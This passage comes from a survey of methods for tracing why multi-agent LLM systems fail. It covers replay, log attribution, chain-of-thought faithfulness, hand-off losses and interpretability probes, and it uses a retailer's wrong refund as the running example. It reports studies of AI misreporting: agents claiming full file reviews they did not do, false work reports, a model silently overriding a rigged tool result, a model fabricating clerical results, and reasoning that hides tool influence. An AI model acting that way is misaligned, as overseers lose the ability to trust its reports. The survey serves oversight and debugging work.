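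A correction that works doesn't necessarily identify where the failure began. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the policy at step 5 and issues a wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy would fix the run, and so would issuing the right amount. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) likewise found that several different changes could each fix the same run. Their method edits the orchestrator's plan or its instructions to a subagent, then resumes from a checkpoint. It fixed 18% to 28% of failed Magentic-One runs and confirmed or refuted 30% to 60% of the suspected causes. A failed repair refutes a suspected cause only if the agents followed the edited instruction, which helps explain why so many suspected causes remained unresolved.

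Some methods that sound like replay don't always rerun the system. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tried up to three corrections per step and reported repairs for 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%). Only the 201 repairs to programming tasks came from a benchmark where it re-executed the corrected run. For the other 354, a model predicted whether the correction would have worked.

### Inferring causes from stored logs

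Other researchers try to identify causes without rerunning the system. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (Ma, Zhu et al., 2025) uses statistical tests on features of logged steps to estimate which steps affected which others, then combines this with Shapley values and simulated corrections to rank the suspected causes. On Who&When, the method found the right step in 36.2% of short runs and 18.2% of long ones. It found the right agent in 48.5% of short runs and 56.8% of long ones, though GPT-4o identified the agent more often on short runs by reading the whole log at once. These figures are imprecise because only a tenth of the benchmark, about 18 runs, was used for testing. Newer models that just read the log also find the right step more often than this method does.

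The method did produce useful repairs. Ma and colleagues took 50 failed runs, had GPT-4o revise the step that the method blamed, and ran the system again from there. The success rate was 37.8%, compared with 15.4% without a repair and 18.3% with a random repair. These results, which required rerunning the system, are better evidence than the rankings alone.

The method is guaranteed to find the true causes only under strong assumptions, including that the recorded context captures whatever affects several steps at once. Its reversal of every link in the data flow is also hard to interpret causally. The paper describes the reversed links as running from cause to effect, but in its own example an agent that sends bad data causes the recipient to fail, so the original links already did. The reversed links may still help trace a symptom back to its source, and removing them lowered step accuracy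 by 8.1 points.

If the search returned the old page in every recorded run, the logs can't directly show what the checker and orchestrator would have done with the current page. Log analysis is still useful for choosing what to test when there are too many steps to replay.

### What breaks a replay

Restarting the whole task is a poor test of a suspected cause, because the steps before it can change too. Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 of the 54 failed at least once. In one failed run, the system had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve. A full restart gave the accepted answer, 30%, without fixing the fault. The system still hadn't found the data and had based its answer on general weather patterns.

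The tool SymTrace restarts the software but returns the recorded result for each model and tool call before the suspect step. It checks that every request matches the record and stops at the first mismatch. Calls from the suspect step onwards are live. Across 536 failures, SymTrace reproduced the failure 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.0% for a full restart. The advantage was larger when it had more recorded steps to reuse.

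A model can give different answers to the same request even when it is set to pick its most likely word each time. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly affects the total, and that order can depend on how many other requests the provider is processing. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) re-sent identical requests with the same random seed to a hosted model, and none of four comparisons matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls matched.

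Most explanations don't need an exact replay. A developer can reuse the recorded steps before the change, run the rest many times, and compare the results with an unchanged control. If they do need an exact replay, they can run an open-weight model on their own hardware with a fixed seed. They should also report how often replayed actions match the recorded ones. Shah recommends this too but gives no figure, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no measured figure for any of the replay methods they discuss.

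A saved copy of a system can omit something that affects what the system does next. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored copies of 24 states in a test environment where tool calls sometimes failed at random. With a 5% failure rate, the continuation differed from the original in 9 states, and with a 20% rate it differed in 20. The copies had omitted the position in the random number sequence that determined which calls failed. Restoring that position removed every difference.

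The right check is to restore a state, change nothing, and compare each step with the original run. Comparing restored copies with one another would not have revealed the problem, because five copies always agreed. Checking the final result would also have missed it, because the scripted agent kept retrying, so the result never changed.

Providers withdraw models and sometimes change the ones they still offer, so a retailer that expects disputes should run its replays soon after a complaint, or use open-weight models and keep the exact version. If the original model is gone, a developer can first measure how often a replacement repeats the recorded actions, then test the replacement and report any result as a finding about that model. Frequent matches would make the finding more relevant to the original run, but wouldn't prove that the original model would have responded to a change in the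 same way.

**Changed websites and documents.** In one of Luan and colleagues' replays, a Wikipedia service that had answered normally in the original run refused a request because it had received too many. The retailer's own documents may also have changed since the refund. For example, someone may have removed the old policy page. The replay should use saved responses and a copy of the search index from the day of the refund. If a changed run makes a request that has no saved response, the developer must simulate the service or mark that continuation as inconclusive.

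**Irreversible actions.** With the real payment tool connected, redrawing step 5 twenty times would send about six more wrong refunds, worth $2,880. The replay software should have no live credentials. A substitute tool can log the requested payment and return a realistic reply, and the outcome function can count the request as a wrong refund. If later steps depend on the payment's effect, such as by looking up the customer's balance, the substitute also has to update a test copy of the account.

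Canale and Soulis' study used 66,074 model calls and 822 million input tokens in total, including its development. Testing steps 2 and 5 of a single refund with 20 continuations each would take far fewer calls, perhaps a few hundred. That is reasonable for a disputed payment but excessive for every refund a retailer handles.

Reading the trace first and replaying only to test the suspected causes takes the least computation. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a way to reduce it further by keeping the earlier steps fixed, editing the context at a single decision and comparing the model's responses there. For example, removing the note about email just before step 6 takes only one model call per attempt. If the orchestrator requests the payment equally often with and without the note, the developer can drop the note as a suspected cause of that decision and run full continuations only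 for the search and the checker.

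## What the agents' written reasoning can explain

Replaying the refund run can show that the checker's approval mattered, but not why the checker approved. The most readable evidence for that is its stated reasoning, the text a model writes before it acts (also called its chain of thought). Suppose the retailer's log kept this text for all three agents:

| Agent | Stated reasoning | What it passed on |
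|---|---|---|
| Policy subagent | "This page allows the refund. It has no date, so it may be old, but the checker will confirm." | "The policy allows this refund", with a link |
| Checker | "The policy subagent has already read the page, and it covers this kind of refund. Approve." | "Approved" |
| Orchestrator | "The policy allows the refund and the checker has confirmed that the page is current. Pay." | The payment request |

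A reviewer could read this in a minute and come away with the plausible explanation that the subagent left the date to the checker, the checker assumed the subagent had dealt with it, and the orchestrator took the approval as confirmation. The rest of the log contains no reasons in ordinary language.

Whether the explanation is right depends on the text's faithfulness, meaning how far it matches what actually produced the behaviour. There are two separate questions here:

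- Does the action depend on the text? The checker might have been going to approve anyway, and the text might only be a justification.
- Does the text mention everything the action depended on? The orchestrator's reasoning leaves out the note about email, which could still have affected the payment.

The answer to the first can be yes while the answer to the second is no, so they need different tests.

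### Swapping the reasoning

One way to test whether an agent's action depends on its written reasoning is to give the agent reasoning it wrote for a slightly different situation, then see which situation its action fits. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) did this with two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. The agent had to move unlocked log files into an archive without touching locked ones. Occasional messages reported that a file's lock had switched but didn't give its new state, so the agent had to work that out from the history.

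The swap had three stages:

1. Make two copies of a saved history that differ only in whether one log file starts out locked.
2. Have the model write its reasoning for each copy.
3. Exchange the two pieces of reasoning and have the model choose its next command.

The table shows how often the model moved the file when nothing changed its lock after the start.

| History | Reasoning supplied | Qwen3-8B (114 pairs) | Qwen3.5-9B (104 pairs) |
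|---|---|---|---|
| File unlocked | None | 18 | 31 |
| File unlocked | Its own, for this history | 45 | 41 |
| File locked | None | 4 | 9 |
| File locked | Its own, for this history | 0 | 0 |
| File locked | Its own, for the unlocked copy | 43 | 41 |

The same reasoning led to a move in 43 of 114 pairs when the file was locked and in 45 when the move was allowed. With the reasoning held fixed, changing the history made a difference in at most two pairs.

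In a second set of pairs, the lock switched once before the decision. Qwen3-8B again followed the swapped reasoning, moving a locked file in 39 of 122 pairs, compared with 4 when it had the right reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B did so in 12 of 303 pairs with the swapped reasoning and 7 with the right reasoning. This is weak evidence either way, because the model rarely moved the file in either case.

The content of the reasoning also mattered. Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 49% of its attempts to move or delete a file when it had no reasoning, and in 6% when it had its own. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots of the same length left the rate at 47%, and replacing it with an accurate table of every file's lock lowered it only to 32%. When Mouseli and Moayedi edited only the statements about locks in finished reasoning, the move changed in just one pair. The models seem to have acted more on the plan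 the reasoning reached than on the individual facts in it.

The experiments also suggest that the best evidence about a step is usually the reasoning written at that step. For Qwen3-8B, writing fresh reasoning at each step lowered the rate of violations by 20.9 percentage points. Also keeping the earlier reasoning in context lowered it by only another 0.5 points, although it helped more in longer runs. When a later switch made an old note wrong, Qwen3-8B without fresh reasoning moved the newly locked file in 31 of 75 cases, compared with 10 when it had no note. Earlier reasoning matters only if the model still had it, and the standard chat formats for both models remove it.

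A retailer whose checker runs on an open-weight model could try the same thing. It would mark the policy page as superseded in a copy of the run, collect the checker's reasoning, insert it into the original run and count the approvals. The published results come from two small models and a toy file system, so a frontier model in a refund system might not follow its reasoning as closely.

### Where stated reasons and decisions come apart

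Comparing what an agent wrote with what it did takes less work. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play poker and checked separately whether the action matched the stated conclusion and whether that conclusion followed from the reasoning before it.

The first answer depended mostly on how Wang extracted the conclusion. One program searched the text for phrases such as "should raise" and took the last match. By that measure, the action contradicted the conclusion in 26.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's decisions and 22.0% of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's. When a program instead read a labelled decision line that each model had to write, the figures were 0.7% and 1.8%. In free text, models tend to mention several options before settling on one, and the phrase search often picked the wrong one. It also found no conclusion in about half of Haiku's responses.

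Anyone who reports that an agent "didn't do what it said" should therefore check the extraction first. Requiring the checker to end its reasoning with a line such as "DECISION: approve" would avoid most of the problem. But a match between that line and the action is only weak evidence that the action depended on the reasoning, because a model whose approval was fixed from the start would probably write a matching line too. The swaps are better evidence.

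For the second comparison, Haiku had to write down its estimated chance of winning, the chance it needed for a bet to pay off, its rule for choosing, and its decision. In one hand, it estimated a 42% chance and needed 16.7%. Its rule was to raise if its estimate exceeded the chance it needed by more than five percentage points, but it decided to call, explaining that the hand was marginal.

Such misapplied rules made up a third of the 653 errors that Wang could classify. The rest were bad estimates and borderline cases. Of the 218 misapplications, 99.5% were in the cautious direction, so they were not random. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut misapplications from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. Misapplied rules accounted for only 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's errors.

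Together, the two studies suggest that an agent usually does what its reasoning concludes, but the facts and rules it states are a less reliable guide to why it reached that conclusion. This affects which repairs would work. If the checker had written that it approves only dated pages, noted that this page had no date, and approved it anyway, better document search would not fix the checker.

### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

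Neither study tests whether the reasoning is complete. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* with 15 open-weight models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters. Each model answered a question after receiving a cue about the user's preferences, such as their politics. The same wording appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. The cue either summarized the preference directly or gave raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it.

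The researchers then took the answers that followed the preference and counted how many came with reasoning that stated a decision to tailor the answer. The rate of undisclosed influence is:

```
undisclosed = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those that disclose it)
```

If half of the answers follow the cue and 60% of those disclose it, for example, 20% of all answers follow it without disclosure.

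All 15 models disclosed less when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Undisclosed influence was 3 to 21 points higher for tool results. All the models also disclosed less when they had to infer the preference.

Prompting did not reliably narrow the gap between models' disclosure of cues from tools and their disclosure of cues from the user. Instructing models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap for seven models and widened it for four. For some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models disclosed less about user cues. Telling the models that a system would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most seven points.

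An answer can match a preference by coincidence, so these figures measure disclosure and don't prove that the preference influenced the answer. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding cases where the model took a firm position without any cue. The exact rates also depend on which model is the judge, although a second judge reproduced the main pattern.

This makes the orchestrator's written reasoning a less reliable explanation, because everything the orchestrator used, apart from the customer's request, came through a tool or another agent. The reasoning doesn't mention the note, but that is poor evidence that the note had no effect. Removing the note and rerunning the step is a much better test.

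### Reasoning spread over several contexts

When one model does everything, its reasoning is at least in one place. An orchestrator usually receives a subagent's final message without the reasoning behind it. Garg (2026) counts this as an advantage in *The Orchestrator's Tax*.

The drawback is that the orchestrator has to infer what a subagent did. In the refund run, it received the word "Approved" and wrote that the checker had confirmed the page was current. Asking it afterwards why the checker approved would only produce another guess. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes how such guesses arise. A component commits to a result while unsure of it and passes it on without mentioning the doubt, and later components treat it as settled. The policy subagent's remark about the missing date disappeared this way.

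In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a hand-off between models weakens a requirement. A reviewer model first correctly identified a step required before an action, such as security approval before sending a document. A second model wrote the hand-off, and a third chose the action without access to the full policy. When the hand-off kept the requirement unchanged, the third model never chose a forbidden action. When the hand-off left the requirement for someone else to resolve later, it was no longer binding in 76.7% of cases, and the third model chose a forbidden action in 60.8%.

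In many of these hand-offs, the agents still mentioned the missing approval but described it as a formality. The researchers replayed 64 damaged hand-offs through two models, with and without the lost details restored. Restoring the details raised recognition of the requirement from 6.2% to 99.2% and cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero. Instructing the models to check authorization cut forbidden actions to 1.6%, even though the hand-offs weren't repaired. A good outcome therefore doesn't show that the agents passed on their findings accurately.

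Sun and colleagues designed the hand-offs to put pressure on the requirement and told the third model not to treat mere caveats as obstacles, so their rates are probably much higher than in an ordinary system. The restoration test is more convincing because it changes only the hand-off.

Repeated summaries lose more information. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) compared two ways of playing a small game with hidden rules eight times. In one, a single agent played every time and kept its whole history. In the other, eight agents each played once and left a 300-character note for the next. Across six models, the chain of notes lost between 19% and 48% of what the single agent gained from its history. Agents that received the complete record did as well as the single agent, so changing agents caused none of the loss.

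Most of the loss came from summarizing earlier summaries. When each writer could consult the full record, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where it was largest, though the weakest of the three models compared benefited less. An investigator should therefore read the original reasoning rather than rely on a later agent's summary of it.

Information can also be lost when an orchestrator delegates work. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), an orchestrator delegated parts of a software project to subagents. In 29 of 292 projects (9.9%), the orchestrator had a detail that the work needed but never passed it on. The benchmark counts details that arrived too late as a different kind of error, so the true rate is higher. In the refund case, the orchestrator may never have told the checker to confirm the date, which is a reason to read the checker's instructions before its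 reasoning.

An agent's report of its work may be false as well as incomplete. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files and compared their final reports with their tool calls. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, the report either claimed full coverage or didn't disclose the gap. Requiring agents to use subagents led to more complete reviews, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete were misleading, depending on the model.

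Smyth and colleagues chose demanding tasks, so the rates may not apply to a check of one policy page. But in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) also found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.2% of 435 reports from developers' actual sessions. In a separate set of disputed claims, overstated success was the most common kind.

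Agents' admissions of failure seem more trustworthy than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), the trace contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed success, and none of the 21 that admitted partial or complete failure. The numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense, so "I did not open the page" deserves more weight than "I confirmed the page is current".

### Self-explanations against an outside audit

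Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) again used poker in *TriEx*, a framework for comparing an agent's explanation with evidence from outside the agent. Before each action, the agent wrote a short explanation and filled in a structured record of its decision. It also kept a profile of each opponent. Two kinds of auditor then checked the explanation: a fixed set of rules based on the state of the game, and six language models that read the whole record.

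By this test, explanations of decisions made before the first shared cards appeared were mostly faithful. Afterwards, when the game was more complicated, the share labelled "rationalized" rose sharply. That label covers contradictions, implausible justifications and missing beliefs that should have mattered.

This doesn't quite show that agents explain themselves less honestly when decisions are hard. The audit checks whether an explanation fits the action and the game, so an accurate explanation of a foolish decision could fail. The auditors also became less reliable in the later stages, which may account for some of the change.

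The language-model auditors agreed only moderately with the rules, with rank correlations between 0.29 and 0.39. Perfect agreement was unlikely because the rules judged only the action. The auditors were much more reliable on simple judgments than on scores. When they assessed the opponent profiles, they were right about whether an agent had overestimated or underestimated a trait at least 94.8% of the time, but the correlations for their finer scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.72. A retailer that uses a model to audit its checker should therefore ask it whether the reasoning contradicts the trace, rather than for a faithfulness score out of ten.

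The strongest causal evidence in TriEx came from editing the opponent profiles that the agent had recorded. Raising or lowering one trait in a profile changed the agent's action about a quarter of the time, and almost 90% of those changes were in the expected direction. This showed that the profiles influenced play, which auditing the text alone could not have established.

An investigator can also ask an agent afterwards what would have changed its decision. According to *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), larger models are better at proposing changes that actually alter their decisions. But one style of prompt made the proposals look more like human reasoning while making them less faithful. If the checker answers that a date on the page would have stopped it, it makes sense to test this by adding a date and running the step again.

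### Reading the reasoning in a disputed case

For the refund, a reasonable procedure would be:

1. Read the reasoning that the acting component wrote at the suspected step, along with its instructions. For the missed check, this means the checker's own text. Note whether it is complete or only a provider's summary.
2. Find the stated conclusion and compare it with the action. A person can do this for one refund, but a review of thousands needs a labelled decision line.
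3. Compare each factual statement with what the component had received by then. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Before You Commit*, list six faults to look for: missing assumptions, invalid preconditions, unjustified inferences, circular reasoning, contradictions and overgeneralizations. The checker's reasoning has an unjustified inference, since reading a page doesn't confirm that it is current.
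4. Compare each agent's reasoning with the message it sent, and that message with the next agent's description of it. The doubt about the date vanished between the subagent's reasoning and its report, and "Approved" turned into "confirmed that the page is current" in the orchestrator's reasoning.
5. List the inputs that the reasoning leaves out, especially tool results and memories. Remove any that could plausibly have mattered, and rerun the step.
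6. If the explanation turns on the reasoning itself, swap or replace it and see whether the action changes.

The third check tests only support, although Yuan and colleagues call reasoning that passes it "faithful".

How strongly an investigator can word a conclusion depends on which of these checks they carried out. They can write "because" only if an experiment supports the causal claim.

| Evidence | Wording it justifies |
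|---|---|
| Only the checker's reasoning | "The checker wrote that the subagent had already read the page." |
| A complete access log also shows that the checker didn't open the page | "The checker approved without opening the page." |
| Replacing its reasoning lowers the approval rate | "The checker approved partly because of what it had concluded in its reasoning." |
| The orchestrator's reasoning leaves out the note, and nobody tested the note | "We don't know whether the note influenced the payment." |
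| Repeated runs without the note give similar results | "We found no sign that the note influenced the payment." |
| Only the orchestrator's account of the checker | "The orchestrator took the approval as confirmation. We don't know why the checker approved." |

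## What looking inside a single model explains about an agent's step

Suppose the checker approved the refund without opening the policy page, and its written reasoning doesn't fully explain why. If its model runs on hardware the retailer controls, an investigator can also examine the model's activations. A language model processes its input through a stack of layers, and an activation is the list of numbers a layer computes for each token (a word or part of a word). Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a model does from its activations and weights.

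### What each method could show about the checker

- A probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from an activation. It usually computes p = σ(w·h + b), where h is the activation, w and b are learned from labelled examples, and σ turns the result into a probability. A probe could show whether the checker's activations contained a sign that it needed to open the page. It couldn't show that the model used that information.
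- Steering adds a chosen vector v to an activation while the model runs, changing h to h + αv, where α sets the strength. It tests whether a push in that direction would make the checker open the page.
- Activation patching copies activations from one run into another, one layer and position at a time. Given two nearly identical runs, only one of which opened the page, it could show which positions and layers carry the difference.
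- Circuit analysis looks for a small set of connected components that together carry out a recognizable computation. The components are usually attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. A circuit could explain how the model got from "the subagent has read the page" to "approve".
- A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. Many features respond to one recognizable topic, so they could show which concepts were active when the checker approved.

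### A web agent that names things missing from the page

Researchers developed most of these methods on short, fixed inputs. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) applies them to an agent that uses Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to carry out tasks on live websites. At each step, the model's prompt contained the task, a simplified version of the page, a list of the available actions and an instruction to choose only from the list. An action counted as hallucinated if it wasn't on the list.

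In one task, the agent had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the CarMax site. It could have clicked the "Shop" link, but it tried to type into a search box that wasn't in the list of page elements. Across 300 episodes and 2,071 actions, 32.6% of the actions were hallucinated. The most common ones involved elements such as "Search", "Explore" or "Find", which many websites have but these pages didn't.

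A probe could often predict the error before the model had written anything. The researchers trained probes on 1,433 actions and tested them on 356 from other episodes. At the last token of the prompt, the best probe had an AUC of 0.80, which means it scores a random hallucinated action higher than a random valid one 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Aghzal and colleagues then used the probes' weights as steering directions. They also tried strengthening selected attention heads and weakening selected feed-forward layers. The table shows how often each intervention turned a hallucinated action into a listed one, and how often it did the reverse. The selector is the part of the agent's output that names a page element.

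| Intervention | Where the researchers applied it | Hallucinations fixed | Valid actions broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | End of the prompt | 41.5% | 10.8% |
| Steering | Start of the selector | 85.4% | 7.0% |
| Steering, with the action list reformatted | Start of the selector | 58.1% | 7.0% |
| Steering | Start of the selector's value | 46.3% | 10.1% |
| Ten heads and three layers, chosen by testing each one's effect | Start of the selector's value | 4.4% | 3.5% |
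| Best combination of heads and layers | Start of the selector's value | 8.9% | 2.4% |

If the best steering result held for every action, the share of hallucinated actions would fall from 32.6% to about 9.5%, and steering would have caused about half of those that remained. An action counts as "fixed" if it appears on the list, whether or not it helped with the task. The percentages seem to come from about 41 hallucinated actions, or 31 with the reformatted list, so the exact rates are uncertain.

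Comparing 85% with 8.9% somewhat exaggerates the difference between the methods, because the researchers applied them at different points in the output. At the same point, steering still fixed far more (46.3%) than the best combination of components (8.9%).

The reformatting only replaced a list in JSON, a common data format, with a numbered list of the same actions. Yet the probes became much less accurate, and the share of errors fixed by the same steering vector fell by 27 percentage points. The direction the probe had learned was therefore partly specific to the prompt's layout. A retailer that changed how its software presents search results to the checker would have to retest any probe and perhaps retrain it.

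### Why the methods didn't find the mechanism

Circuit analysis assumes that a few components account for most of a model's behavior on a task. To look for them, Aghzal and colleagues started with cases where the model had written a valid action and disrupted one component at a time, either by multiplying a feed-forward layer's output by ten or by adding noise to an attention head. Most disruptions had little effect. Those that broke an action tended to produce nonsense, such as a long string of zeros, whereas the errors the model made without disruption were sensible names for elements that didn't exist. Disrupting a component can show that the model needs it to write a valid action, but these disruptions didn't reproduce the error the researchers wanted to explain.

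They had a similar problem with the input. When the model had written "Search", they added noise to one part of the prompt at a time. Noise in the action list cut the probability of "Search" to 0.33, while noise in the task description left it at 0.67. The list mattered, but this didn't show which of its properties led to the error. Restoring the original activation in the last layer brought the probability back almost completely, but that layer directly determines the output, so this is weak evidence of where the decision formed.

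In about half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same selector earlier in the run. In those steps, noise in the list didn't change the agent's choice, because it could copy the selector from its history. Two steps that look the same in a trace may therefore depend on different parts of the input.

Activation patching also requires comparable inputs. In a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, a researcher can change only the landmark, but valid and hallucinated web actions come from different pages, tasks and histories. The researchers tried to make matched pairs by removing the valid action the agent had chosen and rerunning the step. Only 38% of these changes produced a hallucination. One step later, the agent chose the same selector in the original and altered runs in only 28% of pairs, and the pages it had reached in the two runs shared only about half of their words.

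This seems less of an obstacle to explaining one step than to explaining a whole run. The 38% of pairs that worked initially differed by one line of the prompt, although removing a line also shifts the position of everything after it. The retailer could do better because it controls the checker's input. It could make two copies of the subagent's report, one saying "I have read the page" and the other "I haven't read the page", and patch between them at the checker's step, but later steps would still diverge.

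The methods also tend to assume that a decision forms at one identifiable moment. Aghzal and colleagues conclude from the early probe result that the model had committed to the error before it began to write, which may be too strong. A probe could reach 0.80 partly by detecting that a page has no search box, since errors are probably more common on such pages. Steering at the end of the prompt also fixed only half as many errors as steering at the start of the selector, which suggests that much of the decision was still open at the end of the prompt. The probes were more accurate at the start of the selector, but they may have picked up some of the short thought and partial action the model had written by then.

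A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text didn't help much to explain the hallucinated actions. The ten features that differed most between hallucinated and valid actions mostly promoted words unrelated to the error. The researchers suggest training sparse autoencoders on agents' runs instead, which seems worth trying.

The most informative result came from a simpler technique called the logit lens, which converts activations from the middle of the network into the words they most strongly predict. In hallucinated cases, the later layers predicted words such as "Search" and "Find", while in valid cases they predicted words that matched the page. This suggests that in the hallucinated cases the model used a generic strategy without adapting it to the website. The result doesn't explain why this happened on some pages and not others.

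Predicting an error, correcting it and explaining it are therefore different things. The retailer could use a probe that predicts bad approvals to hold those refunds for human review, and steering might make the checker open more pages. Both could be useful even if nobody knew why the checker skips pages. But an investigator who told the customer that "the probe gave this approval a high risk score" would not have explained the decision.

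### Reading whether a tool was needed

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026), of the bank Barclays, studied a decision closer to the checker's, which is whether to call a tool at all. They used two open-weight models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, and Nvidia's Nemotron function-calling dataset, which gives the correct next action for each step. They averaged the activations of the last 32 tokens before each action, converted them into features with sparse autoencoders, and trained two probes on the features. One predicts whether the step needs a tool, and the other whether the next tool call carries low, medium or high risk.

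| Accuracy on held-out steps | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool needed, from features | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| Tool needed, from raw activations | 81.8% | 81.0% |
| Risk level, from features | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| Risk level, from raw activations | 94.0% | 96.3% |
| Risk level, always answering "low" | 88.8% | 86.7% |

The last row, calculated from the paper's counts for the feature probes, shows that their risk scores are less impressive than they look. Almost nine in ten of the dataset's correct tool calls were low-risk, so a probe that ignored the activations and always answered "low" would have scored nearly as well. But it would have missed all 69 steps where the correct action was a high-risk call, while the feature probe identified 49 of them from GPT-OSS's activations.

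The result for missed calls is more useful. In a replay of 760 episodes, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool in 34.2% of the steps that needed one, and the probe flagged about 75.5% of these failures. For the refund, a similar reading would suggest that the checker's activations contained a sign that it should open the page, even though it didn't open it. A developer might then try to get the checker to act on that sign, instead of making its instructions clearer.

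The probe can't show why the model failed to act. Tatsat and Shater trained it on what each step required rather than on what the model did. It flagged 74% of all steps that needed a tool, and almost the same share of those where the model failed to call one, so it probably detects what the request requires rather than what the model is about to do. It also flagged 23% of the steps that needed no tool, so a single warning is weak evidence about a particular approval.

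Tatsat and Shater acknowledge that raw activations gave better predictions on this dataset, but they prefer features because an auditor can inspect the ones behind a warning. However, the strongest features for GPT-OSS had labels such as "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language", so an auditor wouldn't learn much from them about a missed policy check.

Tatsat and Shater also tested whether the features mattered by setting some of them to zero. Removing the top ten changed the probe's prediction in 4 of 10 steps for GPT-OSS, while removing 200 changed it in 1 of 10 for Gemma. This changed only the probe's input, and the language model ran as before. As they acknowledge, the test therefore can't show that the features influenced the model's tool calls.

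### Putting activations into words

Natural language autoencoders describe activations in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. One, the verbalizer V, writes a description of an activation h. The other, the reconstructor R, tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the average error:

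```
‖ h − R(V(h)) ‖²
```

Anthropic used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one case, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 while reading the question and later relied on that answer instead of the tool's.

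The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular output. A feature for "ends in 91", already active before the tool call, contributed more than one for "ends in 92" from the tool's result. This explains the agent's step more fully than the web study did. A provenance graph would correctly record that the tool's result was part of the input to the final answer, but it would not show that the answer came mostly from the model's own calculation.

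The descriptions can contain false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes are more reliable than specifics, and that claims that recur across several tokens are more likely to be true. In the tool case, for instance, references to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took them as a sign that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

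*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested how well a monitor model could use these descriptions to recognize the true account of an activation. The monitor preferred the true account to accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was a fluent account of the same activation with one to four false claims, it chose correctly only 56% to 64% of the time. An investigator who reads that the checker "believed the page was current" should therefore treat this as a hypothesis.

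More training doesn't reliably reduce false claims in the descriptions. In Anthropic's tests, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) reports that unsupported details increased even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports more success from briefly rewarding true claims and penalizing false ones at the end of training.

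Bazzani and Mossing also gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken. They kept only the runs in which it made up a result without disclosing it. Descriptions of its activations sometimes included phrases that pointed to the fabrication, such as "mock license records". Such phrases could help an investigator who suspects that the checker made up its confirmation. Because the test excluded honest runs, it doesn't show how often similar phrases appear in them.

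The evidence that internal methods help to identify causes is less encouraging. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they help a model to predict, from a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, whether the edit would change a particular behaviour. The model was no more accurate with access to natural language autoencoders, sparse autoencoders or models that answer questions about activations than with the transcript alone. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

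Most of these transcripts were ordinary chats, and the test covered only causes that an edit to the prompt can reveal. Karvonen and colleagues also found that Claude Opus could guess the cause in the 491 case from a description of the behaviour, so the attribution graph was more valuable in that case than the idea it confirmed.

In another case, a model invented a file name for a tool call. Using only edits and repeated runs, the researchers traced this to a rule in the system prompt to respond with "NO other text". Without the rule, the model pointed out that the file was missing. A full investigation of this kind costs about $1 to $2. For a disputed refund, replay is probably the better place to start. Internal methods are more useful when nobody can think of an edit to test, or when the edits leave several explanations possible.

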